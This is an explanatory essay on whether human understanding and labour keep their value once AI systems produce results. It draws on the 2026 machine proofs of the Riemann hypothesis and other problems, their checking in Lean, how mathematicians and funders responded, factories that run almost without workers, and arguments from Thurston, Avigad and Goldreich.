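# Human understanding and human work once machines produce the results

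## The question, and the ideas needed to discuss it

People have mostly had to understand a thing, at least in part, to produce it. The mathematician who proved a theorem could say why it was true, and the machinist who cut a part knew how to cut it. Artificial intelligence (AI) and automation are weakening that connection, and mathematicians, philosophers and economists disagree about what follows. Some hold that nobody needs to understand a result once a machine delivers it reliably. Others reply that people have purposes besides getting results. The disagreement extends to whether anyone will still need people to work.

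Two cases from the autumn of 2026 make the question concrete. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and it consisted of 17 million lines of computer code. A day later the communities around the proof-checking software Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No person had read the code through. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Explanations have since started to appear. The longest described so far is *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026),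 a 265-page draft that AI systems wrote under Rubinstein's direction. It still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

The other case is a machine-tool plant in Shenyang, in north-eastern China. Wu and Hong (2026) describe it at ten at night in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the news agency Xinhua. More than ten large machining centres were running, carts were bringing the workpieces, robot arms were clamping them, and almost nobody was in sight. A section head told them that one worker used to mind one or two machines, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50%. Such plants are known in Chinese as "dark factories" because they can run with the lights off. The name is a slight exaggeration, since Zou (2026), in *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践*, found a night inspector in a monitoring room at the side of the hall, watching temperatures and spindle readings on a screen.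 At an ore plant in Wu and Hong's report, staff control the whole process from two kilometres away. So "no workers" means no workers on the floor, much as "no human understanding" of the Riemann proof leaves out the specialists who confirmed that the code stated the right theorem.

### The output argument and the reply to it

An output is the finished result of work, such as a proved theorem, a diagnosis or a shirt, considered apart from how anyone made it. Understanding is a person's grasp of why a result holds or how a thing works, and a person shows it by explaining the thing, adapting it and using it elsewhere. With those two terms the output argument is short:

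1. What people want from a piece of work is its output.
2. A machine delivers that output reliably.
3. So human understanding of the output adds nothing.

The same argument can be applied to human labour as well as to human understanding. By that reasoning, people want the shirt and the machine makes it, so the tailor adds nothing.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that people want only the output and that the machine will stay reliable even if nobody responsible for it understands the output. A hospital may agree that its diagnostic system is accurate today and still wonder who would notice if it went wrong next year.

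Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, comes close to the full argument in *Opinion 84*, which urges mathematicians to trust a computer's output as a "black box". His conditions include well-designed hardware and software and a great many quality-control tests. A more careful version of the argument appears in *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026), which recalls a thought experiment from a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle the truth of any mathematical statement. The machine would make proving largely redundant if proofs existed only to establish truth, and most of the dispute is over whether they do.

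The usual reply is that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that lists of certified theorems describe their work poorly. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, argued this in 1994. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) builds on his argument by imagining that a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, a few years before Andrew Wiles proved it. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is blunter and treats the belief that mathematics exists mainly to prove theorems as a mistake.

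The strength of the reply depends on whose purposes count. Thurston was describing mathematicians. An engineer who needs a theorem in order to trust a cipher may want to know only whether it is true, and most people who buy a shirt don't care how the factory works. The first premise may be quite close to the truth for these people.

### Three questions that people run together

The topic raises three questions, which require different kinds of evidence. Much of the argument goes wrong because people mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

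Do people still need to understand things to get good outputs? This is a question about instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that they do. It uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between what machines have settled and what people have grasped, and says this gap matters because "methods only travel through minds". On this view, nobody can apply a technique to the next problem unless somebody sees why it works. That is a factual claim and could be false. McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method to families of number systems, subject to three published theorems. Human accounts of the original proof were still incomplete at the time. Perhaps Axiom's staff understood enough of the proof to extend its method, or perhaps machines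 can apply a method to new problems without people understanding it.

One question is whether understanding is worth having for its own sake, which philosophers call having final value. The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a clear example of valuing it this way before the 2026 proofs, in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI*. He said that if a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof, he would happily learn it, because he mostly wants to know what is true and why. A machine finding the proof first would not stop him from learning this. Computational Complexity's *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026) asks whether you would be satisfied by a computer-checked proof that P ≠ NP, the best-known conjecture in computer science, if you could not understand it. Anyone who would feel that something was missing, even with no further use for the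 theorem, already places some final value on understanding.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that the real threat to mathematics is that administrators and funding bodies, seeing machines both generate and check proofs, will conclude that human comprehension "no longer needs to be paid for". Mathematicians have looked for reassuring precedents. In the Quanta article, Mark Kisin of Harvard compares the mathematician of the future to a member of an English department, who is usually there to criticise literature and seldom writes any. Another mathematician made a comparison with pianists, who draw audiences for music they did not compose. Critics and pianists are both paid for work that doesn't include the original creation, but neither comparison shows how many posts mathematicians would have or who would fund them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes an appeal to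 colleagues to urgently find good ways of explaining why society should keep a large pool of human experts who may no longer find new proofs. The appeal suggests that those making it do not expect the funding to continue by itself.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An amateur gardener's knowledge of soil may be worth a great deal to the gardener but earn no money. The night inspector in Shenyang is paid whether or not anyone thinks watching a screen is worthwhile in itself. And understanding might be essential to good outputs but still go unpaid, if the buyer can't tell a good output from a bad one.

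### Proofs, formal proofs and Lean

A proof is an argument that starts from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and reaches a conclusion by steps that allow no exceptions. Long proofs pass through intermediate results, called lemmas, each of which needs its own proof. To prove that two even numbers always add up to an even number, write them as 2*m* and 2*n*; their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), which is again twice a whole number. This proof establishes that the claim is true and also lets the reader see why. The question about machine proofs arises because a proof can do the first without the second.

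Mathematicians writing for each other leave out steps that they expect a trained reader to fill in, and a referee has to judge whether enough detail remains. A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic, in a language that a program can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, notes that a person could in theory check such a proof by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer the practical choice. Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to pack spheres, and the formal version of the proof took about 20 work-years.

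Lean is the most popular program for this purpose among mathematicians. It is a programming language in which the user states a theorem and then writes its proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) begins with the theorem that 2 = 2. Lean displays the statement as a goal. The user can type "sorry" as a placeholder, which makes the goal disappear without proving anything, but must later replace it with a real argument. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. Users can also cite theorems from Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 of them by Hales's count, so they don't have to prove familiar results again.

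Lean cannot check whether a statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right but are wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the lines as a well-formed statement. It would reject any attempted proof, since the statement is false, but a different mistake could produce a statement that carries the theorem's name and is true but trivial.

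Verification therefore means checking both that an output is correct and that it is what somebody asked for. Lean does nearly all of the first check. For the second, a person usually has to read the definitions, which can be long. Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it.

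### The economic terms

Economists call one input a substitute for another if it replaces the other, and a complement if it makes the other more valuable. A dishwasher is a substitute for a person washing dishes, while a better oven is a complement to a baker. The same tool is often both. A spreadsheet replaces an accountant's work of adding columns, and makes it more valuable to know which columns to add.

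Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. If a doctor spends an afternoon on forms, the opportunity cost is the value of seeing the patients the doctor would otherwise have seen. The idea also applies to compute, the computing capacity that runs AI systems. In economic models, compute is a factor of production, like labour or land. An hour of compute used to draft letters cannot be used to design drugs.

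Comparative advantage follows from opportunity cost, and it explains how a person could keep a job beside a machine that is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can draft 20 contracts or answer 40 letters in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or answer 10 letters. In the time it takes to answer one letter, the machine could draft half a contract and the person a tenth of one. The person gives up less by answering letters, and so has the comparative advantage in them. As long as machine hours are scarce, the two produce more between them if the person answers letters and the machine drafts contracts.

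The machine takes fifteen minutes to produce the ten letters a person produces in an hour, so no employer will pay more for the person's hour than the price of fifteen minutes of machine time. If that price falls far enough, the person will still have a comparative advantage but will be unable to live on the wage.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It can fall while wages rise. Suppose an economy's income grows from 100 to 300, while its workers' total pay grows from 60 to 120. If the number of workers and prices stay the same, the average wage doubles, but the labour share falls from 60% to 40%. The claim that workers are better off and the claim that they are losing ground to the owners of machines can both be correct readings of these figures.

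Exposure is the extent to which AI can do the tasks that make up an occupation. It measures what is technically possible, so a highly exposed translator would have the same score whether she lost all her clients or took on three times as many.

### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

In October 2026 seven specialists in formal proof described AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*). Hales reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, while the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years. Errors still occur where no program has checked the work. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in a single batch, Buzzard counts three that have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three had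 Lean code. Yates (2026) judged in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that AI had overtaken people in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a program can confirm each step of a formal proof, whereas a doctor has no comparable way to check a machine's diagnosis.

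## Case report: mathematics in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Most of the proofs seem to have been right, but at first hardly anybody understood them. This is close to the situation the output argument describes. The way mathematicians, AI companies and funders responded gives some evidence about whether people still want understanding once they have the result, and about who pays for it.

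### From one proof to several hundred

OpenAI first released ten results on long-standing open problems. In September it announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer. A much larger release followed in October, as 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) recounts. On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

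TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. It published results on 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) relays OpenAI's count, in which the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. Most of the others were general proofs, which have to cover every case.

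OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000 per result.

The result that drew the most attention was a 199-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros all lie in the strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, where it is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. The new proof rules them out wherever the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

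Excluding zeros above 7/8 means that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^16, the error could be as large as 10^14, out of about 2.8 × 10^14 primes. The full Riemann hypothesis would cut the possible error to about 10^8. The October result was much weaker than the full hypothesis, but Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that it would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

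Some of the manuscripts rely on others in the same release. One deals with Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, if it has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the release, so anyone who wants to understand it fully would have to read three unfamiliar papers.

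### The first errors

OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts with the sign error on October 7. One paper's proof used +1 for a quantity that should have been −1 by the paper's conventions. With the sign corrected, a count that the authoring model had found to be zero was no longer zero, so the proof could not use a theorem that requires a zero count. The other two manuscripts used the same construction and failed for the same reason. One of them was on a case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts at the same time. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal at the frontier of mathematics.

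The withdrawal rate of about 0.4%, or three of 722 manuscripts, counts only the errors that came to light in one day, when almost nobody had read the papers. The share of results with formal proofs is more informative. OpenAI had put the main results of 300 of the remaining 719 manuscripts into Lean, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. That is a share of the manuscripts, not of the 372 problems. For the other 419 manuscripts, readers had OpenAI's warning in its repository that some results "could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer-science papers, repeats this warning.

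Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. The work of checking this varies greatly between results. The quasi-Riemann statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so a specialist can read it in one sitting. A theorem about objects that Mathlib doesn't yet define takes much longer to check.

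Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI had not told outsiders its procedure or failure rate. The figure of 4,000 problems answers part of that complaint, since it puts the overall success rate at about 9%, but it doesn't show what happened in the other attempts. A model that stops when it is stuck could have the same success rate as one that writes convincing wrong proofs, but the second model's output would need far more checking. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

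### October 26 and November 20

On October 26 OpenAI published two more results. One proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The other refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long a computer needs to solve a standard logic problem. Computer scientists had based many other results on that assumption. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. People who simplify a proof have usually understood much of it, so understanding may have come quickly here, unless AI systems did most of the simplifying.

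A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, 45 days after the partial result. Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper to explain the argument (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certificate that came a day later (Faisal 2026, *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*).

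The sequence is awkward for anyone deciding what to study. A number theorist who spent October working through the 199-page paper was learning the proof of a theorem that a stronger one would soon replace. The time was not necessarily wasted, because the paper contains a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and makes two existing methods work together, and those ideas may be useful elsewhere. But the result itself now follows from the November theorem, so the methods are almost the only reason to read the paper.

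To confirm that the code proved the right theorem, people had to read only the twenty-odd lines that state it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The line about the zeta function uses Mathlib's own definition, which others had already examined closely. Three more lines extend the theorem to related functions, and Alpöge's release supplied those itself. Two of them cover only zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. If the condition were "at least 0", it would include zeros on the edge of the strip, off the centre line, and the statement would be false. To catch such a mistake, a reader must know where those zeros are but doesn't need to know how the proof works.

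Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has a prize for the Riemann hypothesis too, had not yet recognised the proof on November 25, and that a complete human explanation was still missing.

### Trying to read the proofs

The day after the October release, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs and that the race to understand them had just begun. His account, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), describes one attempt in unusual detail. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent most of her career working towards the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture holds, then for many optimisation problems no practical method can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard one. One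 of the manuscripts proved the conjecture and included a Lean certificate.

Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She asked Astra, an OpenAI model, for two basic properties of one of the proof's components, and it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. The proof also relies on a recursive code that she had never seen and compared to something alien. She still suspects that there is a more natural proof, using a construction that specialists already know.

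Some of her complaints, such as irrelevant citations and scattered definitions, are about the writing. A better model could fix these faults, and OpenAI has promised to improve the citations and exposition in later releases. The strange code is a different problem because it is a new idea, which a reader would have to learn however clearly it was explained. If most of the difficulty in the 722 manuscripts comes from poor writing, machines may soon take over the work of making them readable. If it comes mostly from new ideas, mathematicians have years of learning ahead, although machines may well be the ones teaching them.

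Other reports agree about the writing. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin" (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). Justin Solomon, an associate dean of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said on a podcast that he had given up on the Navier–Stokes proof within its opening pages. His account is weaker evidence, because few people outside the specialism would get far into any proof of that kind.

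These are impressions from the first days and weeks. The outlook was already less bleak by early December, when there were simpler proofs of the October 26 refutation and, for the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein's long AI-written draft. Both suggest that experts look for an explanation even when they have no doubt that the result is true, though they don't show that people will write the explanations themselves.

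The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an outside body at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has tried to influence how the companies publish. Its members include the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI says that it consulted the group and drew on its public recommendations for the October release, which came with rules for revising and citing the papers. It also said it was still looking for a site run by the mathematical community that would meet the group's guidelines. The group can only advise, and OpenAI itself decided to publish 722 papers in one day.

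### How mathematicians responded

The Verge heard from more than three dozen mathematicians, who used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal". Often the same person was both excited and alarmed. Moshkovitz lost a central ambition of her career, but she could also feel vindicated because many colleagues had doubted the conjecture was true. She thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could help them check and carry out.

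Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the change as a move from scarce proofs to abundant ones, and warned that people's ability to verify and understand them may not keep up. Tao's remark implies that understanding is, in economic terms, a complement to proof, meaning that people who can say which proofs matter and why become more useful as the number of proofs grows. This holds only if people want more from a proof than its conclusion, and if machines can't supply the rest as easily as the proof itself.

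The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson thought this position untenable. He argued that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that the objection matters to mathematicians with careers to protect but gives the public no reason to care. A ban would also be impossible to enforce once anyone with a subscription could do the same.

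Aaronson's own case for human understanding is mostly instrumental. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but by so little that he doesn't expect anyone to deploy it. He was still confident that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions would do new things with them, some of them useful. The exception he gave was that people might be happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI models as well. His argument doesn't cover that possibility, which is the one that matters most for the output argument.

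The reactions express fear about jobs, but the effect on careers is still unknown. Experts in the Straits Times report expected graduate students to suffer most. A doctoral student needs a problem that is open but within reach, and a model may now be able to solve such a problem for a few hundred dollars. The Information's *How OpenAI Beat Math* compared the mood with the anxiety that software engineers had felt for months. University hiring and doctoral admissions mostly run on a yearly cycle, so decisions departments made after October will not appear in figures on posts or student numbers until 2027 at the earliest.

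### Who is paying for understanding

Grants provide firmer evidence. On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians adapt to AI, so that they can check, understand and extend the results it produces. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026), the total combines money and other resources from the three partners. OpenAI is giving $5 million, along with models and computing. Anthropic's $5 million consists of money, computing and access to Claude. If the shares add up to the announced total, the foundation is contributing about $5 million.

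The foundation will manage the grants, which pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities. The programme also pays for time and the use of AI tools. The announced uses don't include a permanent post for someone whose job is to understand machine proofs. Part of Anthropic's contribution is access to its own product, which probably costs the company less than its stated value.

If each of the 4,000 attempts cost between $100 and $1,000, the computing for the October release cost between $400,000 and $4 million, excluding the cost of building the model and the extra effort on the quasi-Riemann proof. The $15 million programme is worth several times that. Spread over the 372 problems alone, it would come to about $40,000 each, far more than the computing cost of finding the answer. Understanding a result may therefore already cost more than producing it.

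The sum is small by other standards. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, $15 million would employ a hundred of them for one year. Georgia Tech's *Anton Leykin Awarded AI for Math Fund Grant* (2025) reports that a separate programme, the AI for Math Fund, gave $18 million to 29 teams in its first round, mainly to build AI tools and datasets for mathematics and to widen access to them. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million to outside scientific research through 2027, and $5 million is 2% of that.

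The AI companies also had reasons to pay that have little to do with how much they value understanding. *OpenAI försöker blidka arga matematiker* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that people saw the harsh criticism after the Navier–Stokes announcement as one reason for the donation. The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) makes the same connection. The timing doesn't prove it, since OpenAI had already promised in its October 6 announcement to fund workshops on understanding AI results. That promise came before the reaction to the October release, but after the criticism in September. OpenAI could have wanted both to calm its critics and to have experts work through the proofs, because every error they find is useful to the company.

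Most of the money that pays for human understanding of these proofs probably comes from outside the programme. Moshkovitz was reading the Unique Games proof as a university researcher, and many of the others who opened the manuscripts in October were university researchers too. Universities pay them to teach and do research, at salaries set when finding proofs was still a large part of the job. Universities may keep paying these salaries for years out of habit, or because students still want teachers. The salaries don't yet show what a university would pay someone who only explains what a machine has proved.

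A clearer sign of demand would be a customer who needed the explanation. An engineering firm, for example, might pay a mathematician to work out how far it could adapt a theorem before the theorem stopped holding. The October results have no direct practical use so far, so there is little reason to expect such customers yet. For now, the main buyers of this understanding are a foundation, universities and the two companies whose machines produced the proofs. Any of them could decide that a later model explains proofs well enough.

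## Arguments about whether a proof must be understood

If funders stopped paying people to understand machine proofs, mathematics might lose something it needs to advance, and might also lose something valuable that it could advance without. Mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about this long before 2026, at first over computer proofs that were mostly very long calculations. In many of the older arguments, they assumed that a machine could not also explain a proof, choose the problem or invent the definitions. Machines can now do at least some of this, so those arguments need testing again.

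### The case for doing without understanding

Doron Zeilberger has defended a version of the output argument for many years. *Opinion 84* likens the human mathematics of the future to Sudoku, which people enjoy even though a computer can solve the puzzle in nanoseconds. In *Opinion 196*, Zeilberger (2026) expected about fifty "math grandmasters" to stay professional and compete in tournaments, while everyone else would prove theorems in their spare time and machines would do all the non-trivial work. He still values a kind of understanding he calls "meta-understanding", which seems to mean knowing how to program the machine instead of following each fact it establishes.

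Zeilberger made his case without relying on formal proof. By 2009 he was urging mathematicians to leave formal proofs to logicians and accept less rigour, because he thought they would only then have a reasonable chance of seeing the Riemann hypothesis proved in their lifetimes. But the proof of November 2026 came in the most rigorous form there is. This strengthens the output argument, because its supporters no longer have to ask anyone to settle for a result that is probably true.

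The best argument that a proof need not be understood is that mathematicians already rely on theorems whose proofs they haven't followed. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, recalled learning as a graduate student that he could cite papers without reading them in full, and that some accepted results had no written source. The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), discusses at length how mathematicians use the word "machinery" for theories they apply without knowing every internal detail. If an expert can build on a theorem after reading only the statement, it is hard to see why it should matter that a machine wrote the proof.

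The case for accepting a result that nobody understands is stronger when the result has practical applications. *The Fall of the Theorem Economy*, an online commentary on an essay by the mathematician David Bessis, argues that it could be rational to spend ten billion dollars on computing a solution to the equations for containing plasma, even if nobody understood the solution for a century. It considers the same spending on the Riemann hypothesis less rational, because people mainly want that problem solved for what the solution would mean to them.

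The comparison with ordinary citation is imperfect, however, because there may be nobody who understands a machine's proof. When Thurston doubted an accepted result, he could ask around until he found someone who could explain it, since most results had someone who understood them. A Lean certificate is a better guarantee of truth than a colleague's memory, and Thurston himself came across published theorems that insiders knew to be false. But a colleague is more useful for finding out whether the theorem would still hold under a weaker assumption, unless the machine can answer that question too.

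### Proofs that convince and proofs that explain

The computer scientist Oded Goldreich says a proof can convince people that a claim is true and can also help them understand the claim, including why it is true. For some claims, conviction is enough. Goldreich's *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians* gives the example of √5 ≈ 2.2360679775. People get this number from a computer and use it for whatever they do care about, without trying to understand it. With mathematical theorems, he says, we always want understanding as well.

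"Always" is too strong, given Goldreich's remark that most mathematicians use many claims they don't really understand. But a result that one person uses as a tool may be something another person wants to study. Even the digits of √5 are interesting to a student who is learning how a computer finds them. Whether someone needs to understand a proof depends on their purpose in using the theorem, and that purpose can change.

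A small theorem shows the difference between the two functions. Five is a sum of two squares, 2² + 1², and so is thirteen, 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 4² + 7². This always happens, and one line of school algebra proves it:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out both sides, but the expressions on the right seem arbitrary. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, compares this proof with one that uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is *a*² + *b*², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. The expressions that seemed arbitrary are the real and imaginary parts of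 (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*). The Gaussian proof also gives the reader a method that works elsewhere in number theory. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, which would make little sense if they only wanted to know whether the theorems were true.

The best-known dispute over a proof that convinced without explaining began in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. The theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They reduced the problem to 1,936 maps and used a computer to check them. Many mathematicians disliked the proof, and some still objected decades later. The blog Nanopolitan (2013) relays a discussion in which Efim Zelmanov was pessimistic about machine-generated proofs because he held that a proof is whatever all mathematicians consider to be one.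 Michael Atiyah said that the aim of mathematics is understanding.

Goldreich thinks that objections to the four-colour proof often confuse its two functions, establishing that the theorem is true and helping people understand it. A mathematician may fairly complain that the proof teaches them nothing. Goldreich separates this complaint from the claim that nobody can believe a theorem without understanding it, and he doubts that anyone follows that rule. He does accept one worry about truth, that the program may not carry out the calculation the proof requires.

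Thurston believed the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected a desire for human understanding. He may have understated the doubts. According to Math Scholar's *Are humans or computers better at mathematics?*, flaws in the proof were found later, and a corrected version was not complete until 1995. Formal proof removes most of this kind of doubt but doesn't address Atiyah's complaint, so the Lean community could certify the Riemann proof within a day and specialists could still be dissatisfied with it.

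### What it means to understand a proof

People show that they understand a result by what they can do with it, and the logician Avigad argues that understanding consists of such abilities. For a proof, these include being able to justify each step and to find the proof or others like it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed that most people want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another, even after checking that each is correct.

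The account also covers concepts. A student who understands groups, a basic structure in algebra, can define one, recognise examples, tell different types apart and apply the standard theorems. A single definition can give mathematicians across a whole field new abilities. Riemann's zeta function gave Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin ways of reasoning about primes that earlier mathematicians had lacked, which let them prove the prime number theorem in 1896.

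Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has these abilities. It could be a student, a neural network or a whole research community. On this account, a machine can understand mathematics, and the useful question is which abilities a particular system has. The models behind the 2026 proofs can clearly discover proofs. The irrelevant citations in the Unique Games paper may reflect a weaker ability to identify what an argument depends on, or just careless writing.

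The account leaves out what it is like to understand something. Avigad says that the Gaussian proof typically brings an "aha moment", and Thurston wrote of the joy of learning ways of thinking that simplify and explain. People who value understanding for its own sake may mostly value this experience. A machine's abilities don't give anyone else the experience, though a person might get it from reading a proof a machine found.

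The account is also difficult to use in defence of human mathematicians. If understanding is valuable because of what its owner can do, and a machine can do all of it, the human's ability is redundant. Avigad recognises this problem and ends his chapter by saying that mathematicians need to work out what is distinctly important about *our* understanding, but he leaves the question open.

Whether a machine could teach its understanding to people is easier to judge. Thurston noticed that specialists in the same subfield can often explain a new proof to each other in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour to present in a talk and hours or days to absorb from a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In conversation the listener can interrupt, and the speaker can concentrate on the difficult parts. At a 1980 workshop he found that some parts of one proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an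 hour to explain to analysts, while the reverse was true of other parts. A model that answers questions and adjusts to what the reader knows is closer to a conversation than a journal article is, though it can't yet draw on everything two people at a blackboard can. Nothing in Avigad's account or Thurston's experience rules out a good machine teacher, meaning one whose pupils can do more mathematics afterwards.

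### Understanding as the product

Thurston replied to the output argument that mathematicians succeed when people can think about mathematics more clearly, not when they meet a quota of theorems. He gave the example of beginners with a computer, who may print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they wanted to understand something about primes rather than have the list. Dror Bar-Natan made a similar complaint to Zeilberger in *Responses to Opinion 36*. He had counted 29 uses of "proof" and related words in Zeilberger's piece and none of "idea".

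People often quote Thurston without mentioning the dispute that led him to write. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending his own work. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics, citing as an example Thurston's geometrization theorem, whose proof he never fully published. He therefore had an interest in showing that a mathematician can contribute a great deal without writing everything down. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994), Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but thought it steered away from the main issue, which for them was the reliability of the published record. A Lean certificate now largely meets that concern for the theorems it covers, but it does not resolve Thurston's concern about human understanding.

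Thurston's reply describes what mathematicians do, so it shows only that they value understanding. His experience with foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, is a stronger argument. He proved several dramatic theorems in the subject as a young man, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from it. Graduate students stopped studying it. Thurston blamed his papers, which were very hard for outsiders to read, and the lack of credit left for anybody else, rather than a shortage of interesting questions. He believed neighbouring areas would have advanced much faster if people had kept working on foliations.

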